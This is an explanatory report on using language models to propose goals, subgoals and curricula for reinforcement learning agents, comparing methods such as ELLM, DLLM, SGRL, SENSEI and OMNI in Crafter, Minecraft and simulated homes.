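# Language Models as a Source of Goals and Subgoals for Reinforcement Learning

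## Why sparse rewards make learning slow, and what a language model can add

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It works well when rewards come often, but when they are rare, the program may need millions of attempts to learn something a person would work out in minutes.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. This training also gives it a good deal of everyday knowledge, such as that keys open doors and milk is usually in the fridge. Since 2022, researchers have used this knowledge to help reinforcement learning programs. They prompt a language model for goals worth trying, for the steps that make up a task and, when several programs work together, for which program should take each step.

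### Basic concepts of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by interacting with an environment. At each time step the agent is in some state (in a maze, its position) and picks an action (a step north). The environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. Often the agent sees only part of the state, such as the corridor in front of it, and has to act on that observation and what it remembers. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end point, such as the exit of the maze.

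The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. A final reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so discounting favours agents that finish sooner.

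Reward is sparse when it is zero for almost every action in almost every state. Often the only reward comes when the agent finishes the whole task, so the agent has to find it by luck. Many algorithms explore with the ε-greedy rule, under which the agent takes the action it currently rates best with probability 1 − ε and a random action otherwise. Before the first reward, it has no grounds for rating one action above another, so it wanders, and it tends to dither because each random choice ignores the last. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this by its common name, the hard exploration problem, and lists ε-greedy among the strategies that fail at it.

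Finding the reward once is only a start, because the agent still has to work out which of its earlier actions deserve the credit. A standard method, temporal-difference learning, keeps an estimate V(s) of the return from each state s. After every step to a next state s′, it corrects the estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here η sets the size of the correction. Suppose all estimates begin at zero and the only reward comes at the end of 12 steps. The first success changes the estimate for the last state before the reward and leaves the rest at zero. Each further success extends the change one state further back, so in this simplest version the starting state's estimate stays at zero until the twelfth success. Practical algorithms speed this up by replaying stored experience or by passing corrections back over several steps at once, but long delays still slow them down. The difficulty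 also arises outside games and robotics. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out that a language model in training often gets a single score for a complete answer, and the training method has to spread that score over all the words.

### Why novelty is a poor guide

One remedy is to reward the agent for exploring. Its total reward becomes rᵉ + βrⁱ, where rᵉ comes from the environment, rⁱ is an intrinsic reward that the training method adds, and β sets the balance between them. Some methods give the intrinsic reward for states the agent has not visited before, and others give it for events the agent predicted badly, on the theory that it still has something to learn from them.

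Rewarding an agent for prediction errors fails in a well-known case called the noisy TV. If the maze contains a screen full of static, the agent can never predict the next frame, so it keeps earning rewards by staying in front of the screen. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, call robust exploration near such noise an open problem. They propose rewarding the fall in prediction error since the last update of the agent's model. The error on static doesn't fall, so the reward for watching it is close to zero.

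That deals with noise, but much of what an agent can learn is predictable and still useless. *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (Du, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that tries every possible arrangement of the furniture in a house. Each arrangement is new, but hardly any matter to anyone.

They also measured the effect in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Three novelty-seeking methods each unlocked fewer than 3 of the game's achievements per episode on average. ELLM, the researchers' method of getting goals from a language model, unlocked about 6. An agent rewarded only for sensible goals, from a list the researchers supplied, unlocked about 9. The researchers had added many useless actions to the game, such as eating a zombie, which was bound to put methods that seek any kind of novelty at a disadvantage.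 But the original game has a single "do" action that means "attack" in front of a zombie and "eat" in front of a plant, and few real environments select the sensible action for the agent in this way.

### Goals and two levels of control

An agent that pursues different goals at different times needs a goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), which takes the state s and the current goal g as input. In the simplest scheme, the agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

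Such a policy makes it possible to split control into two levels. The upper level picks a subgoal, and the lower level acts until it finishes, then returns control to the upper level. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual formal version, the option, which consists of a policy, a rule for the states in which it may start, and a probability of stopping in each state. With suitable options, a task of several hundred steps can shrink to a handful of upper-level decisions, which makes credit assignment easier because credit is divided among fewer decisions. Exploration also gets easier, because the agent commits to a stretch of coherent behaviour and a subgoal is closer than the end of the task.

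Choosing a goal and achieving it remain separate problems, as *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL* (Murphy, 2026) explains. The lower level has to learn both to reach the goal and to recognise when it has done so, and Murphy's scheme penalises it for falsely declaring success. The upper level also has to consider what happens after the goal is reached, because two ways of reaching it may earn the same immediate reward while one of them leaves the agent stuck afterwards.

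Splitting a task into subgoals can also do harm. Klissarov and colleagues warn that a decomposition that fits the task badly slows learning or rules out the best policy. In their example, a fixed door-opening skill fails on a stuck door that an agent free to choose each movement might have jiggled open. They add that an agent can use more experience discovering good subgoals than it would have used on the task itself. If the subgoals came from existing knowledge, the agent could skip most of that discovery.

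### A task of twelve actions

If a task has 4 possible actions at each step and only one sequence of 12 actions succeeds, random play succeeds about once in 4¹² = 16,777,216 tries.

With three correct subgoals, set after the fourth, eighth and twelfth actions, the agent can earn a reward for each and practise every stage from the end of the one before. Each stage has 4⁴ = 256 possible sequences, so the whole task takes about 3 × 256 = 768 tries, almost 22,000 times fewer than without subgoals. The agent no longer has to get all twelve actions right in the same try, so the numbers of tries for the stages add instead of multiplying.

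If one of the two intermediate subgoals is missing, the stages on either side of it merge into a single 8-action stage, and the number of tries rises to 4⁸ + 4⁴ = 65,792. That is about 86 times as many as with both subgoals, though random play would need 255 times as many again. Nearly all of the tries are spent on the merged stage, so in this model the total depends mainly on the longest gap between subgoals.

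The example is an idealisation, and most of its assumptions favour subgoals:

- Only one sequence works. Real tasks usually have many solutions, which makes random play less hopeless than it looks here.
- Failed tries teach the agent nothing, while a single success teaches it a stage for good. Real learners need many successes.
- The subgoals are correct, evenly spaced and in the right order, and they cost nothing to obtain.
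- The agent gets its reward exactly when it reaches a subgoal, never by mistake.
- It can start a stage where the last one ended. That takes either a simulator that can restore the position or a reliable replay of the earlier stages. With replay from the start, the 768 tries come to 256 × (4 + 8 + 12) = 6,144 actions, twice as many as without it.

A wrong subgoal can be worse than no subgoal. If it lies off the only path to the goal, the agent learns to reach it and then practises from a state where it cannot succeed.

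### What people know before they start

People seldom search at random. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much worse people play when a game stops looking familiar. They built a browser game with platforms, ladders, spikes, an angry pink enemy, a key and a door. The player had to fetch the key and reach the door, and the only reward came at the end. They then redrew the game to hide one kind of visual knowledge at a time, keeping its structure and shortest solution the same. In other versions, they changed how the game responded to the player. For each version, they recruited 120 new players online and told them to finish as fast as possible, but not what the goal was.

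| Version of the game | Mean time (minutes) | Mean deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Meanings reversed (spikes look like ice cream, the ladder like fire) | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
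| Textured empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden | 20 | 40 | about 9 times the original |

In the original game, nearly all players went for the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players had inferred the subgoals and their order from the familiar pictures. Without the pictures, they still treated each block as a place worth visiting, and they slowed down much more when decoys hid which blocks were objects.

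For comparison, the researchers trained a curiosity-driven agent on a smaller game, because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding meaning, objects or the look of walkable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent. Only removing visual similarity did, roughly doubling the number of interactions it needed, probably because its neural network has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things alike. In an earlier trial with the small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about 4 million with either set.

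The figures have limitations. The agent's averages cover only training runs that succeeded, and so many people gave up on the hardest version that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. For language models, the ranking of the effects matters more. Without knowledge that is easy to put into words, such as what keys and spikes are for, players took between two and three and a half times as long. Losing either the ability to see what counts as an object or the ability to see which things are alike slowed them more. A language model that reads only text cannot get this visual knowledge from a screen, so a captioner, which turns observations into text, has to supply it first.

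Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, Dubey and colleagues put a robot and a princess on the screen and hid rewards in the empty space around them. The 30 human players assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### What "prior" means

In statistics, a prior is the probability of a hypothesis before we see the evidence. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the evidence: p(y | x) ∝ p(y) p(x | y), where y is the hypothesis and x is the observation. *LaMPP* (2023) prompts a language model about how plausible a set of labels for the objects in a picture is, uses the model's probability as p(y), and combines it with the evidence from the picture.

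Work on reinforcement learning mostly uses the word "prior" more loosely than Bayesian statistics does. A commonsense prior is knowledge about what is sensible and possible that a language model has from its training text, and that an agent can use before it has any experience of its own. It often takes the form of a list of goals without probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, enough evidence can overturn a prior as long as the prior gave the truth a probability above zero. A goal missing from the list in effect has a probability of zero, and unless the agent also explores in some other way, it may never gather the evidence that the goal was worth having.

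### Three uses of a language model

Researchers connect language models to reinforcement learning in several ways, and Murphy's overview treats three of them under separate headings:

- Proposing goals. The model outputs a description of an outcome, such as "collect the key", and a separate policy learns by trial and error how to bring it about.
- Choosing actions. The model's output is what the agent does next. The model may serve as the policy itself or, as in the robot system SayCan, help to choose among skills that the robot already has.
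- Writing reward functions. The model outputs a score for the agent's behaviour, or code that computes one, for a task that somebody else has set.

The rest of this report covers methods that use a language model to propose goals. Proposing goals requires less of the model than choosing actions, since the model only has to identify what is worth doing and the learner can work out how to do it. The distinction between proposing goals and providing rewards is less clear, because an agent can't learn from a proposed goal until it is rewarded for reaching it. Every goal-proposal method therefore needs a reward function too, but its distinguishing feature is that the language model chooses what the agent aims for.

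### Two papers from 2022

The idea grew out of work on related uses of language models. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) tested whether a language model could plan household chores without further training. They showed GPT-3 an example chore with its steps, then asked it for the steps of another, using 88 chores from VirtualHome, a simulated home. Human judges rated 78% of GPT-3's plans correct, compared with 70% of plans that people had written in the simulator's stricter format, but only 8% of GPT-3's plans would run. A plan might include "microwave the chocolate milk" when the simulator recognised neither the action nor the object. The researchers then replaced each step with whichever of 47,522 permitted steps was closest in meaning, and had the model continue from the replacement. They also chose an example similar to the chore being planned.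 With these changes, 73% of GPT-3's plans would run, but the share rated correct fell to 66%. With Codex, a related model for writing code, the share that would run rose from 18% to 79%, while the share rated correct fell from 65% to 55%. The models were given no information about the state of the home, and the researchers assumed a controller that could already carry out steps like "grab cup". The experiment therefore tested whether the models contained the knowledge needed to plan chores, but not whether that knowledge would help an agent learn.

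*LMPriors* (Choi, Cundy and colleagues, 2022) used a language model's judgement as extra reward for a learning agent. No learning method does best on every problem, so a good one needs assumptions that suit the task, and the researchers took those assumptions from a language model that read a description of the task. In their test, an agent had to cross a small grid-world island without stepping into the water, although the environment set no penalty for doing so. GPT-3 judged whether it was good or bad to be at a given distance from the water, and the agent received the probability of "good" minus the probability of "bad" as extra reward. This came to −1 in the water, −0.3 next to it, then 0.6 and 0.95 further away. Over 100,000 training steps, the agent entered the water 2,917 times with the extra reward and 8,278 times without it, averaged across ten runs. Extra reward of this kind can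 change which policy is best, and the researchers point to potential-based shaping, a restricted form that cannot, as a safeguard. In this test the agent found the best route with or without the extra reward, so the benefit was fewer accidents during training. Part of the knowledge came from the researchers, whose prompt told GPT-3 that the robot was not waterproof.

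## Asking a language model what is worth trying

In the island experiment, GPT-3 only judged states that the researchers had picked in advance. In ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), the language model generates suggestions for what to do next as the agent moves through its environment, and the agent earns a reward for following any of them. Du and colleagues tested the method in the game Crafter and in a simulated home, and later methods use it as a baseline.

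Training has two phases. During pretraining, the agent's only rewards are those for proposed goals. The researchers then give it a task with its own reward and check whether the pretraining helps.

### Three requirements for a goal

Before ELLM, researchers usually wrote the goals by hand for each environment, along with the rule for deciding when the agent had reached one. The algorithm only chose among these goals, for example by novelty or by learning progress (the recent change in the agent's success rate on a goal). ELLM uses one language model to write the goals and another to recognise when the agent has reached one.

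The goals should meet three requirements:

- Diverse. The more varied the goals, the better the chance that one of them resembles the task the agent will face later.
- Sensible. A goal should be feasible and of a kind that people care about. An agent can chop a tree but not drink one, and people want to drink water but not to walk into lava.
- Fitted to the situation. Chopping a tree is a useful goal only when there is a tree in view.

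A language model can produce varied and sensible goals without any information about the agent, but it needs a description of the current scene to fit those goals to the situation.

### From a scene to a list of goals

That description comes from a captioner, which in Crafter is a short program that reads the simulator's map instead of the picture on the screen. It lists the kinds of thing in view, the object in front of the agent, the inventory's contents and any problem such as hunger. It leaves out how many of each thing there are and how they are arranged.

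The caption goes into a prompt for Codex, the code-writing model from the household-chores study. The prompt lists eight verbs, such as "eat", "chop" and "make", but not the objects they could apply to. Two sample scenes with suitable suggestions show Codex the format. In one, the player sees water, grass, a cow and a diamond and is carrying a plant. The suggestions are to drink water, chop grass, attack the cow and place the plant. The prompt ends with the current scene and the question "What do you do?"

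In the open-ended form of ELLM, the model can suggest any goal it can put into words. In the yes/no form, the researchers list every possible goal and ask the model about each one separately. ELLM accepts a goal if the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No". This form works only where someone can list all the goals, but it guarantees that the model evaluates each one.

ELLM then removes any goal the agent has already achieved in the same episode. Without this filter, agents learned to repeat a few easy goals and explored little else.

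The policy receives the screen image and the caption, and one variant also receives the list of goals. Including the goals made little difference during pretraining, possibly because they are often predictable from the scene.

### How a match becomes a reward

After each action, a second captioner describes what has just happened. A language model called SentenceBERT turns this caption c and each goal g into vectors, E(c) and E(g), which point in similar directions when the sentences have similar meanings. ELLM compares them by cosine similarity:

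Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the sentences have little in common. With k goals on the list, the agent's reward is

r = maxᵢ Δ(c, gᵢ) if this exceeds a threshold T, and 0 otherwise.

Because the formula takes the maximum, an event that matches two goals earns only the larger of the two rewards.

Suppose the agent stands in front of a tree, with grass and a cow nearby. The model suggests "chop tree", "chop grass" and "attack cow", and the filter removes "attack cow" because the agent already attacked a cow earlier in the episode. The threshold is 0.5. The similarities below are invented for illustration.

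| What the agent does | Event caption | Similarity to "chop tree" | Similarity to "chop grass" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chops the tree | "You took wood from a tree" | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Next, chops another tree | "You took wood from a tree" | goal removed | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Or next, chops grass | "You collected a sapling from the ground" | goal removed | 0.38 | 0 |

In the second row, the agent earns the reward for chopping grass by chopping a tree, which is a false match. In the third row, it chops grass but earns nothing, which is a missed match. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would prevent the false match but leave the missed one, and lowering it to 0.35 would do the reverse.

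Both errors occurred in practice. In the main Crafter experiment, the event caption was the name of the action, so goals and captions used the same vocabulary. Du and colleagues also trained a captioner on 847 human and 900 synthetic descriptions. With its freer captions, chopping a tree usually triggered the reward for chopping grass too. Chopping grass never triggered its own reward, because people had described the sapling it yields instead of the action. On average, the agent received no reward for 11% of achievements, and false rewards were common among goals that shared a word such as "wood" or "stone".

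Over three runs, agents trained with this captioner did somewhat worse but still explored fairly well. The test was easier than real deployment because the simulator still reported which actions had succeeded.

### The Crafter experiment

Crafter has 22 achievements, many of which depend on others. Splitting the all-purpose "do" action into verb-noun combinations raised the number of actions from 17 to 260. The researchers also made the game easier by increasing the agent's damage to enemies and reducing the wood needed for a crafting table from two pieces to one. These two changes didn't affect how the methods ranked.

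Over five runs, ELLM averaged about 6 achievements per episode, compared with 9 for the agent given the researchers' own list of sensible goals (the "oracle") and fewer than 3 for the novelty methods. One of the novelty methods rewarded each goal once per episode, as the oracle did, but it also rewarded nonsense such as drinking a tree. The gap between this method and the oracle therefore measures how much common sense helps in this version of the game, and ELLM closed at least half of that gap.

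Turning pretraining into success on a later task proved harder. Fine-tuning, in which the same network continues to train on the new task's reward, worked badly in Crafter for every method, including the oracle. Early in fine-tuning, agents often unlearned even how to walk up to objects. The researchers' explanation is that rewards suddenly became much rarer, so the agent rated its usual actions as worse than expected and dropped them.

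The researchers got better results by training a new agent from scratch and letting the pretrained one guide its exploration. Whenever the new agent was due to take a random action, it took one from the pretrained policy half of the time. Only the ELLM agents had some success on all seven tasks, which included placing a crafting table and mining stone. However, the researchers gave the best variant the sequence of subgoals for each task. Mining stone was so hard that they also added rewards for its intermediate steps.

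### Which suggestions were good, and which earned rewards

For each of two prompts, Du and colleagues sorted the goals that Codex suggested, and those that earned the agent rewards, into four kinds. The second prompt had more detailed instructions than the main one but only two sample goals rather than seven. They used it to check how much the samples revealed. With the main prompt, the samples accounted for 6 of the 10 different good goals that earned the agent rewards.

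| Kind of goal | Examples | Suggested | Rewarded | Suggested, second prompt | Rewarded, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Chop a tree, place a plant | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Unfit for the situation | Make a crafting table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Not sensible | Mine grass, attack a plant | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Impossible in the game | Make a path, place lava | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

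With the main prompt, the share of goals that were not sensible was twice as high among rewarded goals as among suggested ones. Most other mistaken suggestions are impossible to carry out in the game, so they take up places on the list but never earn a reward. For example, an agent can't drink water where there is none, and no action in Crafter makes a path. But the altered game counts a goal as achieved once the agent performs the named action in front of the named object, so an agent can achieve "mine grass" at any patch of grass.

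If the game had only removed the goals that the agent could not carry out, about 20% of the rewarded goals would have been senseless. The actual figure was 32.4%, so a senseless suggestion was nearly twice as likely as a good one to end in a reward. The second prompt gives a similar ratio. Training therefore corrects suggestions that fail when tried, but reinforces pointless ones that are easy to carry out.

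Agents trained with the second prompt explored about as well as before, although only a third of its suggestions were good. A few good goals can apparently be enough, as long as the bad ones are unachievable or harmless. Mining grass in Crafter, for example, wastes little more than the agent's time.

These percentages leave out the goals that the model never suggested. Codex never proposed making a wooden pickaxe. The player needs one to mine stone, stone tools to mine iron, and iron tools to collect diamonds, so the agent got no reward for a step that much of the game depends on. The agent could still make a pickaxe by chance, but nothing in pretraining would encourage it to do so again. Du and colleagues suggest adding a novelty reward, telling the model what the agent has achieved so far, putting facts about the game into the prompt, or fine-tuning the model on the game.

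### Tidying a simulated home

The second test used Housekeep, in which a robot has to put misplaced objects where they belong without being told the correct places. Those places come from a survey of people. Du and colleagues used four single-room scenes with five misplaced objects each. Unlike in Crafter, the actions were mostly small movements: step forward, turn, look up or down, pick up, and put down.

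The yes/no questions went to text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. For each object and each possible place, the question was whether the object should go there. The agent earned rewards for picking up an object that was not yet in an approved place and for putting it in one.

| | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct places the model accepted | 85.7% | 87.5% | 50% | 66.7% |
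| Wrong places the model rejected | 93.8% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 87.6% |

The second row looks better than it is, because most places are wrong for any given object. If 5 of 100 combinations were correct, a model with the accuracy measured in scene 3 would approve two or three correct placements and about six wrong ones. Some of the model's "errors" were matters of taste, such as approving a vase on the living-room table.

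In three of the four scenes, ELLM agents put more objects in the right place during pretraining than agents trained with the novelty methods. The lead was much larger in scenes 1 and 2, where the model accepted most of the correct places. Fine-tuning also worked better than in Crafter, probably because the proposed goals and the final task were nearly the same. But agents that saw the goals got worse when fine-tuning began. ELLM encoded the whole list of goals as one piece of text, so changing a single goal changed the entire input.

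### Replacing event captions with images

The error rates above are for Codex and text-davinci-002, which are several generations old, and are weak evidence of how often a current model would suggest mining grass. ELLM would have other problems with any model because it depends on captions, rewards one event at a time, and needs a new answer whenever the scene changes. Later methods changed each of these features.

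*Towards A Unified Agent with Foundation Models* (Di Palo, Byravan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early variant in which a simulated robot arm had to stack coloured objects. The language model FLAN-T5 turned the instruction into subgoals, such as "The robot is grasping the red object". The method checked the camera images from each episode against these subgoals without captions of events, using CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into comparable vectors, and accepted matches that scored above 0.8. The agent learned by imitating its own episodes up to the point where they reached a subgoal or completed the task.

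Stacking all three objects takes as few as four actions, but an agent acting at random needs more than a million steps to do it once. The agent with subgoals learned the task quickly, while one without them had not yet earned any reward. CLIP needed fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples from the simulator, and the subgoals followed a few fixed sentence patterns, so it is unclear how well this kind of matching would work with freely worded goals.

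### DLLM: hints inside a learned world model

*World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (Liu, Huan and colleagues, 2025) introduces DLLM (Dreaming with Large Language Models), the main successor to ELLM. DLLM builds on an agent with a world model, a network that learns from experience to predict what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after each action. The agent can then practise on imagined sequences, which are 15 steps long in DLLM.

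DLLM also trains the world model to predict the vector for each event's caption. The language model proposes up to five goals every 10 or 20 steps, and the agent stores them with its experience. When the agent later imagines a sequence from a stored moment, it compares the predicted events with the goals for that moment. DLLM can therefore reward an imagined path that reaches a goal several steps later, whereas ELLM can reward a goal only when the agent actually reaches it.

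The intrinsic reward at imagined step t is

rₜ = α Σₖ wₖ,ₜ iₖ

where wₖ,ₜ is the cosine similarity between the predicted event and goal k, and α sets the overall scale. Goal k counts only at the first step of the sequence where the similarity exceeds 0.5. The factor iₖ, the size of the reward for that goal, shrinks as the goal becomes familiar. To measure familiarity, DLLM trains one network to reproduce the output of another, fixed network with random weights, using the goals in the stored experience. The error is large for new goals and small for common ones. The measure depends on how often the model has proposed a goal and not on whether the agent has mastered it, so a hard goal that comes up constantly loses its reward too.

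Unlike an ELLM agent in pretraining, the DLLM agent also receives the environment's own reward. Liu and colleagues compared it with the best other method in each of three environments:

- HomeGrid, a simulated home with tasks given in words: 41.8% more reward than Dynalang, a world-model agent that also reads text. Liu, Huan and colleagues (2024), in the first version of the same paper, gave 27.7%, measured on a smaller map.
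- Crafter: a score 21.1% higher than that of Achievement Distillation, a method without a language model, after 1 million steps.
- Minecraft, with one point for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond: 10.0 points against 9.1 for DreamerV3, the world-model agent from which DLLM takes its design.

The Crafter result depends on how the game is scored. If sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i, the score over N achievements is

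exp[(1/N) Σᵢ ln(1 + sᵢ)] − 1

The formula favours agents that occasionally do difficult things, because going from 0% to 1% on a rare achievement adds as much as going from 49% to 99% on a common one. After 1 million steps, DLLM's total reward was 12.4, slightly below Achievement Distillation's 12.6.

Liu and colleagues also changed parts of DLLM to see which ones mattered:

| Method | Crafter score after 1 million steps |
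|---|---|
| DLLM with GPT-4 | 26.4 |
| DLLM with GPT-3.5 | 24.4 |
| DLLM with half the intrinsic reward | 23.9 |
| Achievement Distillation | 21.8 |
| DLLM with twice the intrinsic reward | 20.3 |
| DLLM with goals proposed without seeing the agent's situation | 19.2 |
| DLLM with repeated rewards for a goal within a sequence | 17.1 |
| Dynalang | 16.4 |
| DreamerV3 | 14.5 |
| DLLM with rewards that never shrink | 14.3 |

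Goals that suited the game but ignored the agent's situation gave a better score than DreamerV3, and fitting them to the situation added another 7 points. The advantage disappeared without shrinking rewards, so good goals helped little unless the agent had an incentive to move on from the easy ones. Dynalang received the language model's goals as input but earned no reward for reaching them, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the reward.

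Agents trained with GPT-4's goals did slightly better than those trained with GPT-3.5's, although more of GPT-4's goals were flawed. In Crafter, 38.8% of GPT-4's goals did not fit the situation and 10.8% were not sensible, compared with 20.6% and 8.3% for GPT-3.5. But 38.2% of GPT-4's goals were both achievable at that moment and new in the episode, compared with 17.4% for GPT-3.5. As with ELLM's second prompt, the share of bad suggestions did not reliably predict how well the agent would learn. After 5 million steps, the agents' scores were almost equal, at 38.1 with GPT-4 and 37.6 with GPT-3.5.

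### How much of the gain comes from the goals

ELLM did very badly in Liu and colleagues' tests. It scored 0.3 points in Minecraft, and its reward in Crafter after 5 million steps was 6.0, compared with 15.4 for DLLM. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the goals from that of the learning algorithm, because the original ELLM uses DQN, an algorithm from 2013, while DLLM builds on a much stronger one.

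Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning*, later tested ELLM with a newer language model, DeepSeek-V3, on Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter. After 5 million steps, ELLM's reward was 12.2, about twice Liu and colleagues' figure. Its score was 28.4, against 24.8 for PPO, a standard algorithm with no language model. But PPO's scores had a standard deviation of 5.7 over five runs, so a lead of 3.6 points is weak evidence that the goals helped. To limit the cost of queries, Qi and colleagues asked for new goals only every 200 steps. The scene may change completely in that time, which probably held ELLM back.

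Their own method, SGRL, avoids the problem by having a language model write a program that proposes goals. The program reads the text description at each step and returns three goals with priorities, which the language model revises every 2 million steps. SGRL scored 33.8 and was the only method in the comparison to collect a diamond within 5 million steps. After 10 million steps, it scored 43.9, but only 35.3 without the priorities. Some of its advantage came from a separate feature, in which the language model picks out the actions relevant to each goal and steers the agent towards them. Without this feature, it scored 40.0.

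### Exploration without worded goals

*SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) criticises ELLM for relying on accurate captions and high-level actions, which real robots seldom have. The criticism about actions applies more to Crafter than to Housekeep, although even in Housekeep "pick up" is a single action that would take a real arm many movements.

SENSEI rewards an agent for finding interesting situations instead of giving it goals in words. The agent first explores by seeking out situations that are hard for its world model to predict. GPT-4 then compares pairs of images from this exploration and picks the more interesting image in each pair. A network trained on these choices can score any image for interestingness. The agent's world model learns to predict this score, so the agent no longer needs GPT-4 once it begins exploring with the new reward.

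A SENSEI agent heads for states with a high predicted score. Once it reaches one, the reward for uncertainty gets more weight, which encourages it to try something new there. In a dungeon game, it might walk to a key and then pick it up. SENSEI agents interacted more with the objects that mattered for the task than agents that sought only uncertainty did.

Unlike a goal-conditioned policy, an agent trained with SENSEI doesn't learn to pursue a particular outcome on request, because its reward measures how interesting a state is.

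## Choosing which proposed goals to practise

A language model can suggest more sensible goals than an agent has time to practise. Some are too easy to teach the agent anything, some are far too hard for it, and some lead to nothing useful. ELLM didn't track how the agent's skill at each goal changed during training. Later methods do, and researchers call the resulting practice schedule a curriculum.

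### Learning progress

One common rule is to practise the goals with the most learning progress, meaning those on which the agent's success rate is changing fastest. If the rate stays at 95%, the agent has little left to learn, and if it stays at 0%, the goal is probably too hard for now. A rise from 10% to 30% suggests that practice is helping.

*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) tested the rule in Minecraft, where each instruction named an item for the agent to obtain. The researchers added a bonus for items that the agent could not yet get reliably. With both, the agent learned much faster than when it practised all items equally, and it performed far better in the end.

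Success rates are noisy, so they need smoothing first. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, keep two running averages for each task. The first, p_recent, follows the latest test results, and p_gradual follows p_recent with a delay. Learning progress is the gap between them:

LP = |p_recent − p_gradual|

If p_recent is 0.30 and p_gradual is 0.18, learning progress is 0.12. The formula ignores the sign of the change, so a task the agent is forgetting also gets more practice. Zhang and colleagues rescale both averages before subtracting, which makes a rise from 5% to 10% count for more than one from 85% to 90%.

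Another common rule is to favour goals of intermediate difficulty, which the agent achieves about half the time. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) uses a version of this rule without a language model, and measures difficulty only after the agent has had several episodes to adapt to the goal.

Neither rule helps with goals that the agent has never achieved. Suppose one agent can reliably collect 32 pieces of wood and another can't find a tree. Both have a success rate of zero on collecting 64 pieces, and that rate has never changed. The first agent is almost ready for the goal, but its record on that goal doesn't show this. Many methods therefore reserve some practice for randomly chosen goals.

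### OMNI: leaving out the boring tasks

Choosing tasks by learning progress also doesn't exclude tasks that are learnable but add little. An agent that can collect one piece of wood can then learn to collect two, three and four, and its success rate on each new task will change as it learns. OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) uses a language model to filter out such tasks. The prompt contains a description of the environment, a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and a question about which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. OMNI multiplies the practice weight of every rejected task by 0.001.

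The main test used a version of Crafter in which the agent doesn't need to eat or fight. Zhang and colleagues took 15 of the game's achievements as the interesting tasks. They added 90 boring ones, such as collecting a set number of pieces of wood, from 2 to 10, and 1,023 tasks the agent always failed. They used GPT-3 for the filtering in this test and GPT-4 for a second test in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions.

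The third test used a simulated kitchen, AI2-THOR, and had no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 proposed new tasks after reading what the agent could and could not do, and wrote code to check whether the agent had succeeded. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned once the agent succeeds in 20% of attempts in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60% in the kitchen.

| Test | Random choice | Learning progress alone | OMNI |
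|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring tasks (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting tasks only (15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI (1,364 tasks) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen (unlimited tasks) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, agents trained with OMNI even learned more of the boring tasks, although they practised them little. GPT-3's choices worked almost as well as those of an ideal judge that the researchers built. However, most boring tasks were easy to recognise, because the researchers had made them by changing a number in an interesting one. OMNI also did well when the boring tasks were combinations or synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood".

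The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the two other methods drew their tasks from random combinations, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing the bread. Some of OMNI's lead therefore comes from having sensible tasks to choose from, and the test doesn't separate this from the benefit of choosing well.

Zhang and colleagues also expect the filter to become less reliable if someone trains a task generator to satisfy it. The generator could learn to produce tasks that the language model rates as interesting but people do not. They suggest correcting the model with human feedback as training goes on.

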